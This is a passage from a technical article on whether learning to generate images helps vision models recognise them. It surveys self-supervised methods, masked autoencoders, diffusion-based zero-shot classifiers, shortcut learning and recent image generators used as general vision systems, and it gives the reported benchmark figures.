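Tschannen and colleagues also compared networks for scoring how well two halves of an image match. Simple networks gave better features than flexible ones, even though the flexible ones gave better estimates of the shared information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) later corrected the contrastive loss so that it measures shared information accurately, but this did not improve the features.

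### Predicting features instead of pixels

Two further methods do without both pixels and wrong candidates. The first is DINO, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2021. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and no labels:

1. Cut several crops from an image. Show the large ones to the teacher, and all of them to the student.
2. Let each network give a probability to every item in a long list of categories, which have no meaning at the start.
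3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same image.
4. Move each of the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's: w_teacher ← m · w_teacher + (1 − m) · w_student, with m just below 1.

The teacher's output is a soft label, but no person or earlier network supplied the knowledge in it. The student could reduce its loss to zero if both networks put every image in the same category. DINO prevents this by subtracting the teacher's average output from each output, so no category can dominate, and by sharpening the teacher's probabilities, so they cannot all stay equal.

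DINOv2 also hides patches of the image and has the student predict the teacher's features for them. DINOv3, from 2025, adds a method that keeps the features of individual patches stable over long training, according to the survey of pretrained networks in *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025).

The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022, relies on the hidden parts alone. The image version works as follows:

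1. Hide several large blocks of an image and let the network compute features for the rest.
2. Let a slowly updated copy of the network compute features for the whole image.
3. Train a small predictor, which knows where the hidden blocks are, to predict the copy's features for them.

In latent prediction, a model predicts the features that a copy of itself gives to hidden blocks of an image, rather than the pixels in those blocks. If grass fills a block, a model that predicts pixels has to guess at every blade. The copy may give nearly the same features to all grass, in which case the latent model only needs to infer that the block contains grass. According to *DINOv3* (2025), predicting learned features leads to more powerful and higher-level representations than predicting pixels.

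The loss in DINO and JEPA does not measure how many bits it takes to encode the image. The features omit too much detail to transmit a photograph, and the network itself influences how much they omit. Hinton's comparison of bits per example therefore has no clear meaning for these methods.

### What a pixel model learns first

A loss on pixels penalizes errors in every detail, including details nobody can see. Changing a colour value by 1 on its scale of 0 to 255 makes no visible difference. If the last binary digit of each value is close to random, a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 bits of such detail, or 40% of the 7,680 bits that a good diffusion model uses to encode the whole image. In 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel found that one of the first successful diffusion models used more than half of its code length for these images to describe differences too small to see.

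Another problem with squared error is that it favours whatever varies most, as in the example of brightness and shape. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun tested how much this matters for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A classifier trained on high-variance directions in the images, containing 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on low-variance directions containing only 20% reached 55%.

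An autoencoder also learns the high-variance part of the data first, and much faster than the rest, so its reconstructions may look convincing long before its features are useful. Krizhevsky's RBM showed a similar delay in 2009.

In another of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, two autoencoders of the same design were trained on photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes, and one was also trained to predict the labels. They reconstructed images equally well, but classification accuracy at a given reconstruction error ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction loss therefore hardly distinguishes good features from poor ones. The result is still somewhat encouraging for pixel prediction, because it means that a network with enough capacity can learn good features and also reconstruct images well.

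The analysis also helps explain why learning to generate worked so well on handwritten digits. For images without a background, the directions needed for reconstruction and for classification largely agreed, even when the code was only a fifth as long as the input. The agreement was weaker for CIFAR photographs and weaker still for Tiny ImageNet. More classes and higher resolution also reduced it. Hinton used MNIST, which has ten classes of small digits on a blank background and was therefore about the most favourable case for learning to generate.

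### Hiding most of the image

One way to make pixel prediction more useful is to make it harder. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, did this by hiding three quarters of each photograph:

1. Divide the image into 196 square patches and remove 147 of them at random.
2. Let a large network, the encoder, compute features for the 49 visible patches.
3. Add a marker at each empty position, and let a small network, the decoder, predict the missing pixels from the features.
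4. Train both networks to reduce the squared error on the hidden patches.
5. Discard the decoder and use the encoder on complete images.

BERT hides about 15% of its tokens, but a network can fill small gaps in a photograph by extending the surrounding colours and lines. When three quarters of the image is missing, the network must use some information about what the image shows. Raising the share of hidden patches to 75% improved the accuracy of a linear probe from 54.6% to 73.5%.

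Training loss is a poor guide to which of several different tasks will produce the most useful features. When He and colleagues kept one patch in every four on a regular grid, the task was easier, the loss was lower and the reconstructions were sharper, but linear-probe accuracy fell to 66.0%. Image GPT's features did improve as its loss fell, but its task stayed the same.

Balestriero and LeCun's theory also supports masking, which can make the features learned through reconstruction more useful for classification, although the best size of the hidden patches differs between datasets. For linear networks, they proved that adding random noise to every pixel, another common way to make reconstruction harder, does not change how useful the features are for classification.

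Fine detail also turned out to have some value. When Kaiming He and colleagues removed the finest detail from the targets by keeping only the 96 most variable directions of each patch, the features became slightly worse, with linear-probe accuracy falling from 73.5% to 72.3%.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

The ranking of methods can depend on how their features are tested. With a linear probe, masked autoencoders scored lower than MoCo v3, a contrastive method. When He and colleagues also retrained the last of the encoder's 24 layers, the masked autoencoder's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%, overtaking MoCo v3. Its features contained information about the class that a linear classifier could not use.

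Fine-tuning the whole network gave the following results. All the methods used the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and every photograph had a label.

| Training | 86 million parameters | 304 million | 632 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| MoCo v3, then labels | 83.2% | 84.1% | – |
| Masked autoencoder, then labels | 83.6% | 85.9% | 86.9% |

This supports Hinton's strong claim that learning from the images first helps even when every image has a label. The benefit also grows with the size of the network, from 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points, as expected if labels constrain a large network too little. Pretraining took 1,600 passes through the images, compared with 200 for training on labels. But the accuracy from labels alone had levelled off as the networks grew, even though He and colleagues had added strong measures against overfitting. More labels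 also helped, as networks pretrained on a private Google collection of 300 million labelled photographs improved with size in much the same way.

### The case for pixels in 2025

Masked autoencoders still produced worse ready-made features than the DINO series. In December 2025, Yang, Li and colleagues argued in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* that the cause was the masked autoencoder's design, not its use of pixels as the training target. The best features of a 32-layer encoder appeared as early as layer 20. The researchers suspected that the decoder was too small to reconstruct the pixels by itself, so the encoder's last layers had to do part of the reconstruction.

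Their model, Pixio, has a decoder with 32 layers instead of 8 and hides larger blocks of the image, so that the network cannot copy from adjacent patches. It also has several outputs, instead of one, to describe the whole image. The researchers tested each change by labelling every ImageNet photograph according to its nearest neighbours in feature space, which requires no further training. The deeper decoder raised the accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. In a separate test, hiding blocks of two by two patches in the original design added 19 percentage points. Blocks of eight by eight worked poorly because the rest of the image did not determine what they contained.

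Pixio was trained on two billion web photographs, with more weight on those that were hard to reconstruct. The largest version has 5.4 billion parameters, and a smaller, distilled version has 631 million. The table compares the smaller version with a DINOv3 network of 841 million parameters, which was also distilled. In the depth and segmentation tests, both networks stayed frozen and only an added output network was trained.

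| Test | Pixio | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth indoors, error (lower is better) | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Depth on roads, error (lower is better) | 2.210 | 2.386 |
| Camera position from two photographs, indoors | 80.5 | 68.5 |
| Segmentation of everyday scenes | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| Segmentation of satellite images | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Robot control, average of four test suites | 78.4 | 75.3 |

In segmentation, which means naming the class of every pixel, the two models scored about the same on everyday scenes (50.2 and 50.3) with a simpler, linear output network. Pixio's lead in estimating depth grew with the linear network, so distances are unusually easy to extract from its features. But DINOv3 was slightly better at depth when the researchers trained whole networks on artificial scenes and tested them on real roads.

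DINOv3 remained ahead on ImageNet classification with a linear probe. Retraining each encoder's last layer narrowed the gap considerably, as it had for the original masked autoencoders.

DINOv3 and Pixio are similar in scale but were trained on different photographs. ImageNet's training images made up about 10% of what DINOv3 saw, because its developers repeated them many times, while Pixio's developers, Yang and colleagues, did not deliberately include any. When Yang and colleagues trained their method on ImageNet's photographs alone, its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 77.2%, compared with 59.5% after training on two billion photographs from the web. Depth estimation was better with the web photographs, which reduced the error from 0.395 to 0.321. DINOv3's advantage in classification may therefore be due as much to its training photographs as to its training target.

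### Naming objects and measuring scenes

The cleanest comparison with labels comes from He and colleagues' 2021 experiments, which used the same photographs and network for every method. The researchers pretrained a network with 304 million parameters in three ways, then fine-tuned it on tasks that require more than naming one object.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Finding objects | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
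| Class labels | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 53.3 | 53.6 |

Pixel prediction scored about four points higher on both, although the contrastive features had been better for naming objects with a linear probe. The kind of task seems to matter more here than the number of bits in the signal. A class label is the same wherever a cow stands in the image, and a contrastive network learns from random crops that position is unimportant. To estimate the distance to each part of the cow, a network needs the edges, shading and positions that both kinds of training encourage it to discard. A depth map has a number for every pixel, so many more of the image's bits are relevant to it.

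For most of this period, however, generative pretraining trailed the other methods overall. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, but they also report that a commercial image generator, after a little extra training, beat leading specialist systems at both segmentation and depth estimation.

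## Can a generative model classify better than a classifier?

In pretraining, a generative model only supplies features, and a second stage of training turns them into a classifier. A generative model can also classify images itself. Generative models used this way have seldom beaten the best classifiers on ordinary test images, but they have often done better on images that differ from the training set.

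### Bayes' rule

The method needs a generative model of each class, p(image | class), and the prior, p(class), which is how common the class is. The classifier multiplies the two and picks the class with the largest product. It can ignore the denominator in Bayes' rule, p(image), because it is the same for every class.

Suppose a model of sevens codes the five-by-five picture of a seven in 10 bits, and a model of ones codes it in 14. The picture has a probability of 1/1,024 under the first model and 1/16,384 under the second, which is 16 times lower. If the two digits are equally common, the picture is a seven with probability 16/17, or 94%. If ones are 20 times as common as sevens, the probability falls to 16/36, or 44%, and the classifier labels the picture a one.

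If a photograph takes 7,000 bits under one class and 7,004 under another, only the 4-bit difference affects the odds. The classifier therefore relies on a small difference between two large numbers, and a slightly inaccurate model could get that difference wrong.

The digit autoencoders that Hinton and colleagues built in 1994 worked this way. Each image was assigned to the digit whose autoencoder reconstructed it with the least squared error. Squared error can stand in for code length if the pixels scatter around the reconstruction in a bell curve of fixed width, because −log p(image | class) then rises in proportion to the squared error. The digits were equally common, so the prior made no difference. The error did not include the bits needed to state each autoencoder's short code, so an image could vary in the directions that the autoencoder had learned without raising the error.

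The researchers pointed out that the errors also reveal doubtful cases. Two digits may give almost equally good reconstructions of an image, or none may give a good one. An ordinary classifier's ten probabilities add up to 1 even when the picture shows a cow instead of a digit. Hinton's 2006 generative network, which misclassified 1.25% of MNIST's test digits, also chose the label that best fitted its model.

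### Fewer examples, but a higher final error

Ng and Jordan (2001) showed in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that whether a generative or a discriminative model classifies better can depend on the number of training examples. They quoted Vapnik's advice against solving a more general problem on the way to the one that matters. By that advice, using a generative model to classify should be a mistake.

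They compared two simple classifiers for yes-or-no labels, naive Bayes and logistic regression, both of which separate the classes with a straight boundary. Naive Bayes is a generative model that treats the features of an example as independent within each class, so p(image | class) is a product with one factor per pixel. Training it only requires counting. If a pixel has ink in 30 of 50 sevens, the estimated probability of ink at that pixel in a seven is about 0.6. Logistic regression is a discriminative model that gives each pixel a weight and adjusts the weights to predict the labels.

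With unlimited examples, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because it finds the best straight boundary, while naive Bayes finds the one that follows from its independence assumption. But naive Bayes can get close to its own final error rate with far fewer examples. If each example has n features, the number of examples needed may grow in proportion to n for logistic regression, but only to log n for naive Bayes.

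The logarithm comes from the counting. Naive Bayes has to estimate 2n frequencies, one for each feature in each class. The chance that an estimate from m examples is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m), so the chance that any of the 2n estimates is that far off is at most 4n · e^(−2ε²m). Setting this to 1% gives the number of examples that are enough for each class:

m = ln(400n) / (2ε²)

For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, m is 633, and with a hundred times as many pixels it rises only to 863. Each image includes an observation of every pixel, so adding pixels adds observations as well as frequencies to estimate. This is a simple case of Hinton's argument that an image constrains many parameters at once.

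Naive Bayes can misclassify examples even when its estimated frequencies are accurate, because it adds up one term per feature and many small errors can accumulate. Ng and Jordan's result therefore also requires the total to be far from zero for most examples. This holds if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features are not too strongly correlated within a class. Photographs fit the second condition poorly because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated.

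Together, the two results suggest that the error curves will often cross. For instance, naive Bayes might level off at a 15% error rate after 50 examples, when logistic regression is still at 25%. After a thousand examples, logistic regression might be down to 10%. Ng and Jordan found this pattern in most of the 15 small datasets they tried. In the others, logistic regression had not overtaken naive Bayes by the time the data ran out.

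The crossing does not always happen. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and added 16 simulated datasets. When the simulated data matched a generative classifier's assumptions, that classifier did best at every training size they tried. When the data badly violated the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and the generative classifiers had no convincing early lead. Both results are compatible with the theorem, which allows the two limits to be equal and does not guarantee a fast start on every dataset. Xue and Titterington concluded that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in a model of the data or in a model of the label given the data.

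The speed of naive Bayes also comes largely from its crude assumption that features are independent. In 1975, Bradley Efron found a much smaller advantage for a generative classifier that models how the features vary together. Ng and Jordan explained that estimating those relationships takes a number of examples at least proportional to n, rather than log n. A modern image generator models such relationships in great detail, so the theorem does not predict how it would compare with a modern classifier.

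The result may still apply to the last step of classification. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theorem to more than two classes and to the loss used in practice to train logistic regression. They also trained both classifiers on the frozen features of pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its limit sooner in every case. The researchers saw the crossing with networks pretrained on labels, and took this as a sign that such networks learn different features from self-supervised ones.

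*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of modern transformer on text and found that the two regimes vary with the architecture and training method. It recommends choosing between the approaches based on how much data is available and how quickly the classifier has to answer.

### How an image generator classifies a photograph

In 2006, generative models of ordinary photographs were too poor for this kind of classification. Diffusion models changed that, and Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, opened their paper with the title of Hinton's 2006 report. They used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model that removes noise from an image with the help of a written prompt. To classify a photograph x, they proceeded as follows:

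1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a horse".
2. Choose a noise level t and a random noise pattern ε, and mix the noise with the photograph: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t is close to 1 for little noise and close to 0 for a lot.
3. Let the model predict the noise under each prompt, c, and record the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖².
4. Repeat with other noise levels and patterns, and average the errors for each prompt.
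5. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

The right prompt helps the model denoise the image. With suitable weights for the noise levels, the average denoising error gives an upper limit on the image's code length under that prompt. Choosing the class whose prompt gives the lowest error therefore applies Bayes' rule with equal priors and an approximate p(image | class).

The error varies much more from one noise pattern to another than from one prompt to another. Li and colleagues therefore tested every prompt on the same noisy images, which cancelled out most of this variation. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, developed almost the same method at the same time. In their tests, sharing the noise reduced the computation about a hundredfold, and dropping unlikely classes early reduced it by another factor of eight to ten.

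### Accuracy and cost

The table compares Stable Diffusion with two contrastive models, the smaller of which is a version of CLIP. None of the three models trained on the labels of these test sets.

| Test set | Stable Diffusion | CLIP (ResNet-50) | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Pet breeds | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Aircraft models | 26.4% | 19.3% | 42.3% |
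| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |

Stable Diffusion beat the smaller contrastive model but fell well short of the larger one. Clark and Jaini got a similar result with Google's image generator Imagen, which reached 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.1% for a large CLIP model. But Imagen used images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and CLIP's accuracy fell to 63.4% at that resolution.

Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on Stable Diffusion's internal features, using each dataset's full set of labels. On six of eight datasets, this classifier was less accurate than using the diffusion model itself to select the prompt. The model's noise predictions therefore provided information about the class that this classifier did not extract from the features.

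The models in the table differ in size and training data, which makes the comparison unreliable. For example, Stable Diffusion's developers had discarded small and unattractive images, and only 3.4% of the ImageNet test photographs would have passed their filters. For a fairer test, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet's photographs and their class labels. Its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 77.7% for a standard 101-layer network trained on the same photographs and 81.2% for the best classifier in the comparison. The diffusion model was trained with mirror images as its only data augmentation, and without the elaborate measures against overfitting that such classifiers usually need.

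On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the same diffusion model got 30.2% right, while the best of the seven classifiers got 20.8%. Part of this gap may exist because the set's makers chose photographs that a standard classifier had got wrong, which puts similar classifiers at a disadvantage. On two other sets of unfamiliar photographs, the diffusion model did no better than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

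The clearest objection is that the method is slow. Even with early elimination of unlikely classes, Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph, because it had to consider 1,000 prompts. The 2,000 photographs in the ImageNet test would take one processor 23 days. An ordinary classifier needs a single pass through its network. Smaller images would speed up the method by a factor of 16 or more, and Li and colleagues found that first ruling out most classes with a weak ordinary classifier saved time and improved accuracy. Clark and Jaini nevertheless described their method as a way to study what image generators have learned, not as a practical classifier.

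### Shape, texture and human errors

Image generators also make different mistakes from ordinary classifiers. Most networks trained on labels recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Researchers test this with altered photographs, such as one of a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

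*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compares three image generators with dozens of classifiers and with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. It also measures whether models and people fail on the same images, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two observers are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

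| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

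People had an average shape bias of 96%, and all three generators came close. Imagen's errors were the most human-like of any model in the study, although people agree with one another more closely, at about 0.39 according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). ViT-22B, trained on four billion images, was clearly more accurate than the generators on the altered images. All three generators were also much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, which they had trouble drawing too.

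The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the shape bias has little to do with generating images. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with diffusion-style noise added. It never learned to generate images, but its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so a network that works with noisy images has to rely on outlines. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti had a shape bias of 92%, and it generates an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text, rather than by removing noise.

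These scores can also depend on the wording of the prompts. CLIP's shape bias was 80% with a single prompt per class and 57% with an average over 80 prompts. Diffusion models may be less sensitive to wording. In Clark and Jaini's tests on CIFAR-100, accuracy varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points across four prompts, although they used clearer class names where needed, such as "crane bird" for "crane".

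The 2026 study looks for the best match with human vision between the two kinds of training, as its title indicates. It tests shape bias, shared errors, and whether a model's probabilities match the spread of answers people give to the same CIFAR-10 image.

### Misleading cues in the training set

A classifier can do well on its training set by using a cue that correlates with the label. If nearly all the cows in the photographs stand on grass, a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers avoid this. They trained every model from scratch on the same data, so unequal training sets can't explain differences in the results. They used diffusion models for images. For text, they trained a small language model with a class marker at the start of each passage, so that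 it learned p(text | class).

The table shows accuracy on each dataset's hard cases, in which the cue is misleading or the examples come from a new source. The "best remedy" is the best of three methods that other researchers designed to make ordinary classifiers rely less on such cues.

| Task | What misleads or changes | Ordinary classifier | Best remedy | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
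| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex of the person | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Land use in satellite images | Region and year | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | Group mentioned | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on hard cases in all five tasks, though only narrowly for hair colour. It was also more accurate on ordinary test examples in three of the five. For toxic comments, however, it was much less accurate on ordinary examples, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%.

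Li and colleagues' explanation resembles the feature competition that Song and colleagues described. Once a classifier can predict most labels from the background, its loss on those examples is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative model still has to model the bird. In the experiment on comments, the gradient from typical examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but rose slightly during training for the generative one.

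The diffusion model in the image comparisons had 395 million parameters, while the smallest ordinary classifier had 26 million. But larger classifiers did no better on the bird photographs, and in the main text comparison the generative model was smaller than the classifier.

Another test is some evidence against Hinton's advice to generate first. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict both the text and its label, hoping that learning to generate would improve its features. Its accuracy on the hard comments was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same network trained on labels alone. When the network learned p(text | class) and classified by Bayes' rule, it reached 61.4%. So the gain came from using the generative model as the classifier, not from generally better features. The test used only one dataset, though, and the network learned both tasks together rather than generation first.

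Generative classifiers do not always resist misleading features. Li and colleagues studied a case with one reliable feature, one misleading feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. A simple generative classifier gave the misleading feature almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable within each class, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard cases. The generative classifier gives most weight to the feature that varies least within a class, which may not be the one people care about.

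### Can the background outweigh the object?

With a perfect generative model, the bits needed for the background would not outweigh the difference between the classes, even in a photograph that contains far more grass than cow. Suppose that nine in ten cows stand on grass and one in ten on sand, and that the reverse is true for horses. A sandy background is then nine times as probable for a horse as for a cow, which counts log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits against "cow", however many pixels the sand covers. The details of each grain take the same number of bits under both classes, so they cancel out. If the animal's shape favours "cow" by more than 3.2 bits, the photograph is classified as "cow".

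Real models are imperfect. If the prompt changes a model's estimate of the bits needed for a 7,000-bit background by just 0.1%, the 7-bit difference can reverse that decision. Clark and Jaini observed a mistake that may have a similar cause. They showed Imagen pictures of two simple objects, such as a small yellow sphere and a large grey cube, and tested whether it favoured "a yellow sphere" over "a grey sphere". It was right 73% of the time, and it often chose the colour of the larger object when it was wrong. Clark and Jaini suggest that when an image is very noisy, information about the colour of a large area reduces the denoising error more than information about which object has that colour.

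Imagen made no mistakes when both prompts described both objects and differed only in which colour went with which shape. CLIP was close to chance on both versions of the task. The results on bird photographs are also encouraging, because the diffusion model classified most of the hard cases correctly even though the background covers much of each picture.

Fine detail may be a bigger problem than the background. In 2023, Li and colleagues compared two ways of adding up the errors at different noise levels. One weights every level equally. The other corresponds more closely to the image's true code length in bits and gives more weight to low noise levels, where little but fine detail remains to be restored. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.1% with equal weights to 74.0% with the weights closer to the true code length.

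## Can modern image generators recognise what they can draw?

A diffusion classifier has to test a separate prompt for every class, so it can take many minutes to classify one photograph. Since 2025, researchers have tried the more direct method of showing a generator a photograph and asking it to draw the answer, for example by colouring every cow yellow. This work comes closer than earlier work to testing Hinton's slogan on ordinary photographs.

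### Vision tasks without extra training

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with Veo 3, a video generator from Google, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a picture as the first frame of an eight-second video and a written instruction for what should happen next. To find edges, for instance, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while the objects faded away. Veo 3's developers had not trained it for such tasks. The researchers made 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored numerically.

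Veo 3 scored 0.77 for finding edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist system. When asked to cover each object with a flat colour, it scored 0.74 for overlap with the correct outlines (the area both shapes share divided by the total area they cover). It also solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%. But it did worse than chance at completing visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object.

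These figures are favourable to Veo 3. They count the best of ten attempts, and the overlap score uses the best of the 1,920 frames in those ten videos. A user without the correct answer would not know which frame to pick. The overlap test also used 50 easy photographs, each with one to three large objects. A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and could solve some of the puzzles itself. However, Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

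However, a badly worded instruction can make a model seem less capable than it is. The overlap score fell from 0.74 to 0.66 when the researchers asked for a white background instead of a green one, perhaps because so much footage uses green screens.

### Drawing answers in a code

Veo 3 often goes on animating a scene after it has finished the task, and its pictures are hard to convert into exact measurements. To deal with this, Gabeur and colleagues gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro some extra training in how to present its answers. They mixed a small share of vision tasks into its original training data and called the result Vision Banana.

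To label every pixel of a street scene, Vision Banana works as follows:

1. The user gives it the photograph and a list of classes with a colour for each, such as red for people and blue for sky.
2. It generates a new picture in which each region has the colour of its class.
3. A simple program assigns each pixel to the class with the nearest colour.

Distances need a continuous scale of colours. Gabeur and colleagues used a path through the possible colours from black to white, and placed an object d metres away at this fraction of the path:

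f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

An object 1 metre away is 17% of the way along the colour scale, one at 10 metres is 75%, and one at 100 metres is 99%. Nearby distances therefore get most of the colours, which suits tasks such as grasping objects with a robot. The formula can also be reversed, so a program can convert each pixel of the generated picture into a distance in metres.

The table compares Vision Banana with specialist systems, including Meta's SAM 3 for segmentation and Depth Anything 3 for estimating distances. Like Vision Banana, the systems in the middle column had not trained on data from the collection used for the test. The depth score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

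| Test | Vision Banana | Best comparable specialist | Specialist trained on the test's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
| Objects described in a phrase | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 |
| Separate objects of one kind | 47.5 (with Gemini) | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 |
| Depth, average of four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | – |

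Vision Banana beat the comparable specialists on all four tests, but specialists trained on the test's own dataset did much better. On Cityscapes, Vision Banana trailed them by 14.3 points, three times its lead over SAM 3.

Much of Vision Banana's large lead in separating objects comes from Gemini, Google's language model. Most questions in that test are about something that is not in the picture, and Gemini decided which ones to skip. The final score is roughly outline quality multiplied by a measure of how well the system recognises whether an object is present. For outlines alone, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and the specialist DINO-X scored 55.2. With Gemini's decisions, DINO-X would have had a final score of about 46, almost the same as Vision Banana's.

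Vision Banana's lead in depth estimation is also uneven. It did better than Depth Anything 3 on two of the four datasets and worse on the other two, and its higher average comes mainly from one indoor collection. Over six datasets it averaged 0.882, and the specialist model UniK3D averaged 0.823. But on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 0.643 and UniK3D scored 0.840. However, Vision Banana used no information about the camera, which Depth Anything 3 requires. Its extra training on depth also used only computer-rendered scenes, so it must have learned what real photographs look like before that training.

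### Did the ability come from generating images?

Gabeur and colleagues argue that the extra training only taught the model a format for its answers, and that it had already learned to understand images by generating them. This resembles Hinton's account, in which labels only name what a network has already found. To show that the change was slight, they report that people preferred Vision Banana's pictures to those from Nano Banana Pro 53.5% of the time for new images and 47.8% of the time for edited ones. However, the extra training still included the original image-generation data, so the model would probably have kept its ability to generate images even if it had also learned a great deal about vision.

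Each extra example also contained much more information than a class name. A choice among the 19 Cityscapes classes takes up to 4.2 bits per pixel, so a million-pixel map has a raw size of 4.2 million bits. Its entropy is far lower because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but it still contains much more information than the word "cow". The researchers describe the share of vision data in the training mixture as very low, which could still be many examples if the mixture was large. Other models had annotated the photographs used for segmentation. If those models had learned from human labels, Vision Banana would have received some of that information through their annotations, much as a student network learns from a teacher's soft labels.

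Nano Banana Pro had also learned from text, since it generates pictures from written descriptions. It may have learned from text which things people call a pavement and which a road. To find out how much of its ability came from generating images, researchers would have to give the same extra training to a network of similar size that had learned from the same images and text in another way, such as from labels or by contrastive learning. Gabeur and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their results show that an image generator can become a very good general vision system, but not that generating images is the best way to train one. Vision Banana also needs far more computing power than the specialist models.

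### The same puzzle answered in pictures or words

*OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with BAGEL, a model that can both read and produce text and images. The experiment uses two kinds of puzzle. In Jigsaw, a program cuts an image into four pieces and shuffles them. In Zoom-In, it shuffles four views of the same image at different magnifications. The model can answer either puzzle by drawing the pieces or views in the right order, or by writing the order as a list of numbers. The two versions of each puzzle differ only in the form of the training signal.

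BAGEL has separate parameters for understanding and for generating, but the two sets exchange information through shared attention. Training it to draw answers can therefore change the parameters it later uses to answer in words. The researchers compared six training orders, each with 1,000 written answers and three random seeds, and tested the model only on answering in words.

| First stage | Second stage | Effect of adding more drawn answers |
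|---|---|---|
| Written answers | – | (no drawn answers) |
| Drawn answers | Written answers | Steady gains |
| Drawn answers | Both mixed | Steady gains |
| Drawn answers, shared parameters frozen | Both mixed | Weaker or less stable gains |
| Both mixed | – | Weaker or less stable gains |
| Both mixed | Written answers | Weaker or less stable gains |

This is some of the best recent evidence for Hinton's advice to learn to generate before learning to recognise. Both successful methods first trained on drawing alone and let that training change the shared parameters. Hinton's best MNIST network in 2006 also learned to generate first, then to generate and recognise together.

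The model was also more likely to write the correct answer to a puzzle if it had drawn the answer correctly. After training with 30,000 drawn and 1,000 written answers, it wrote the correct order for 88.2% of the Jigsaw puzzles that it had drawn correctly and 64.3% of those that it had drawn wrongly. For Zoom-In, the figures were closer, at 90.9% and 86.7%. Part of this link may arise only because some puzzles are easier than others, whether the answer is drawn or written.

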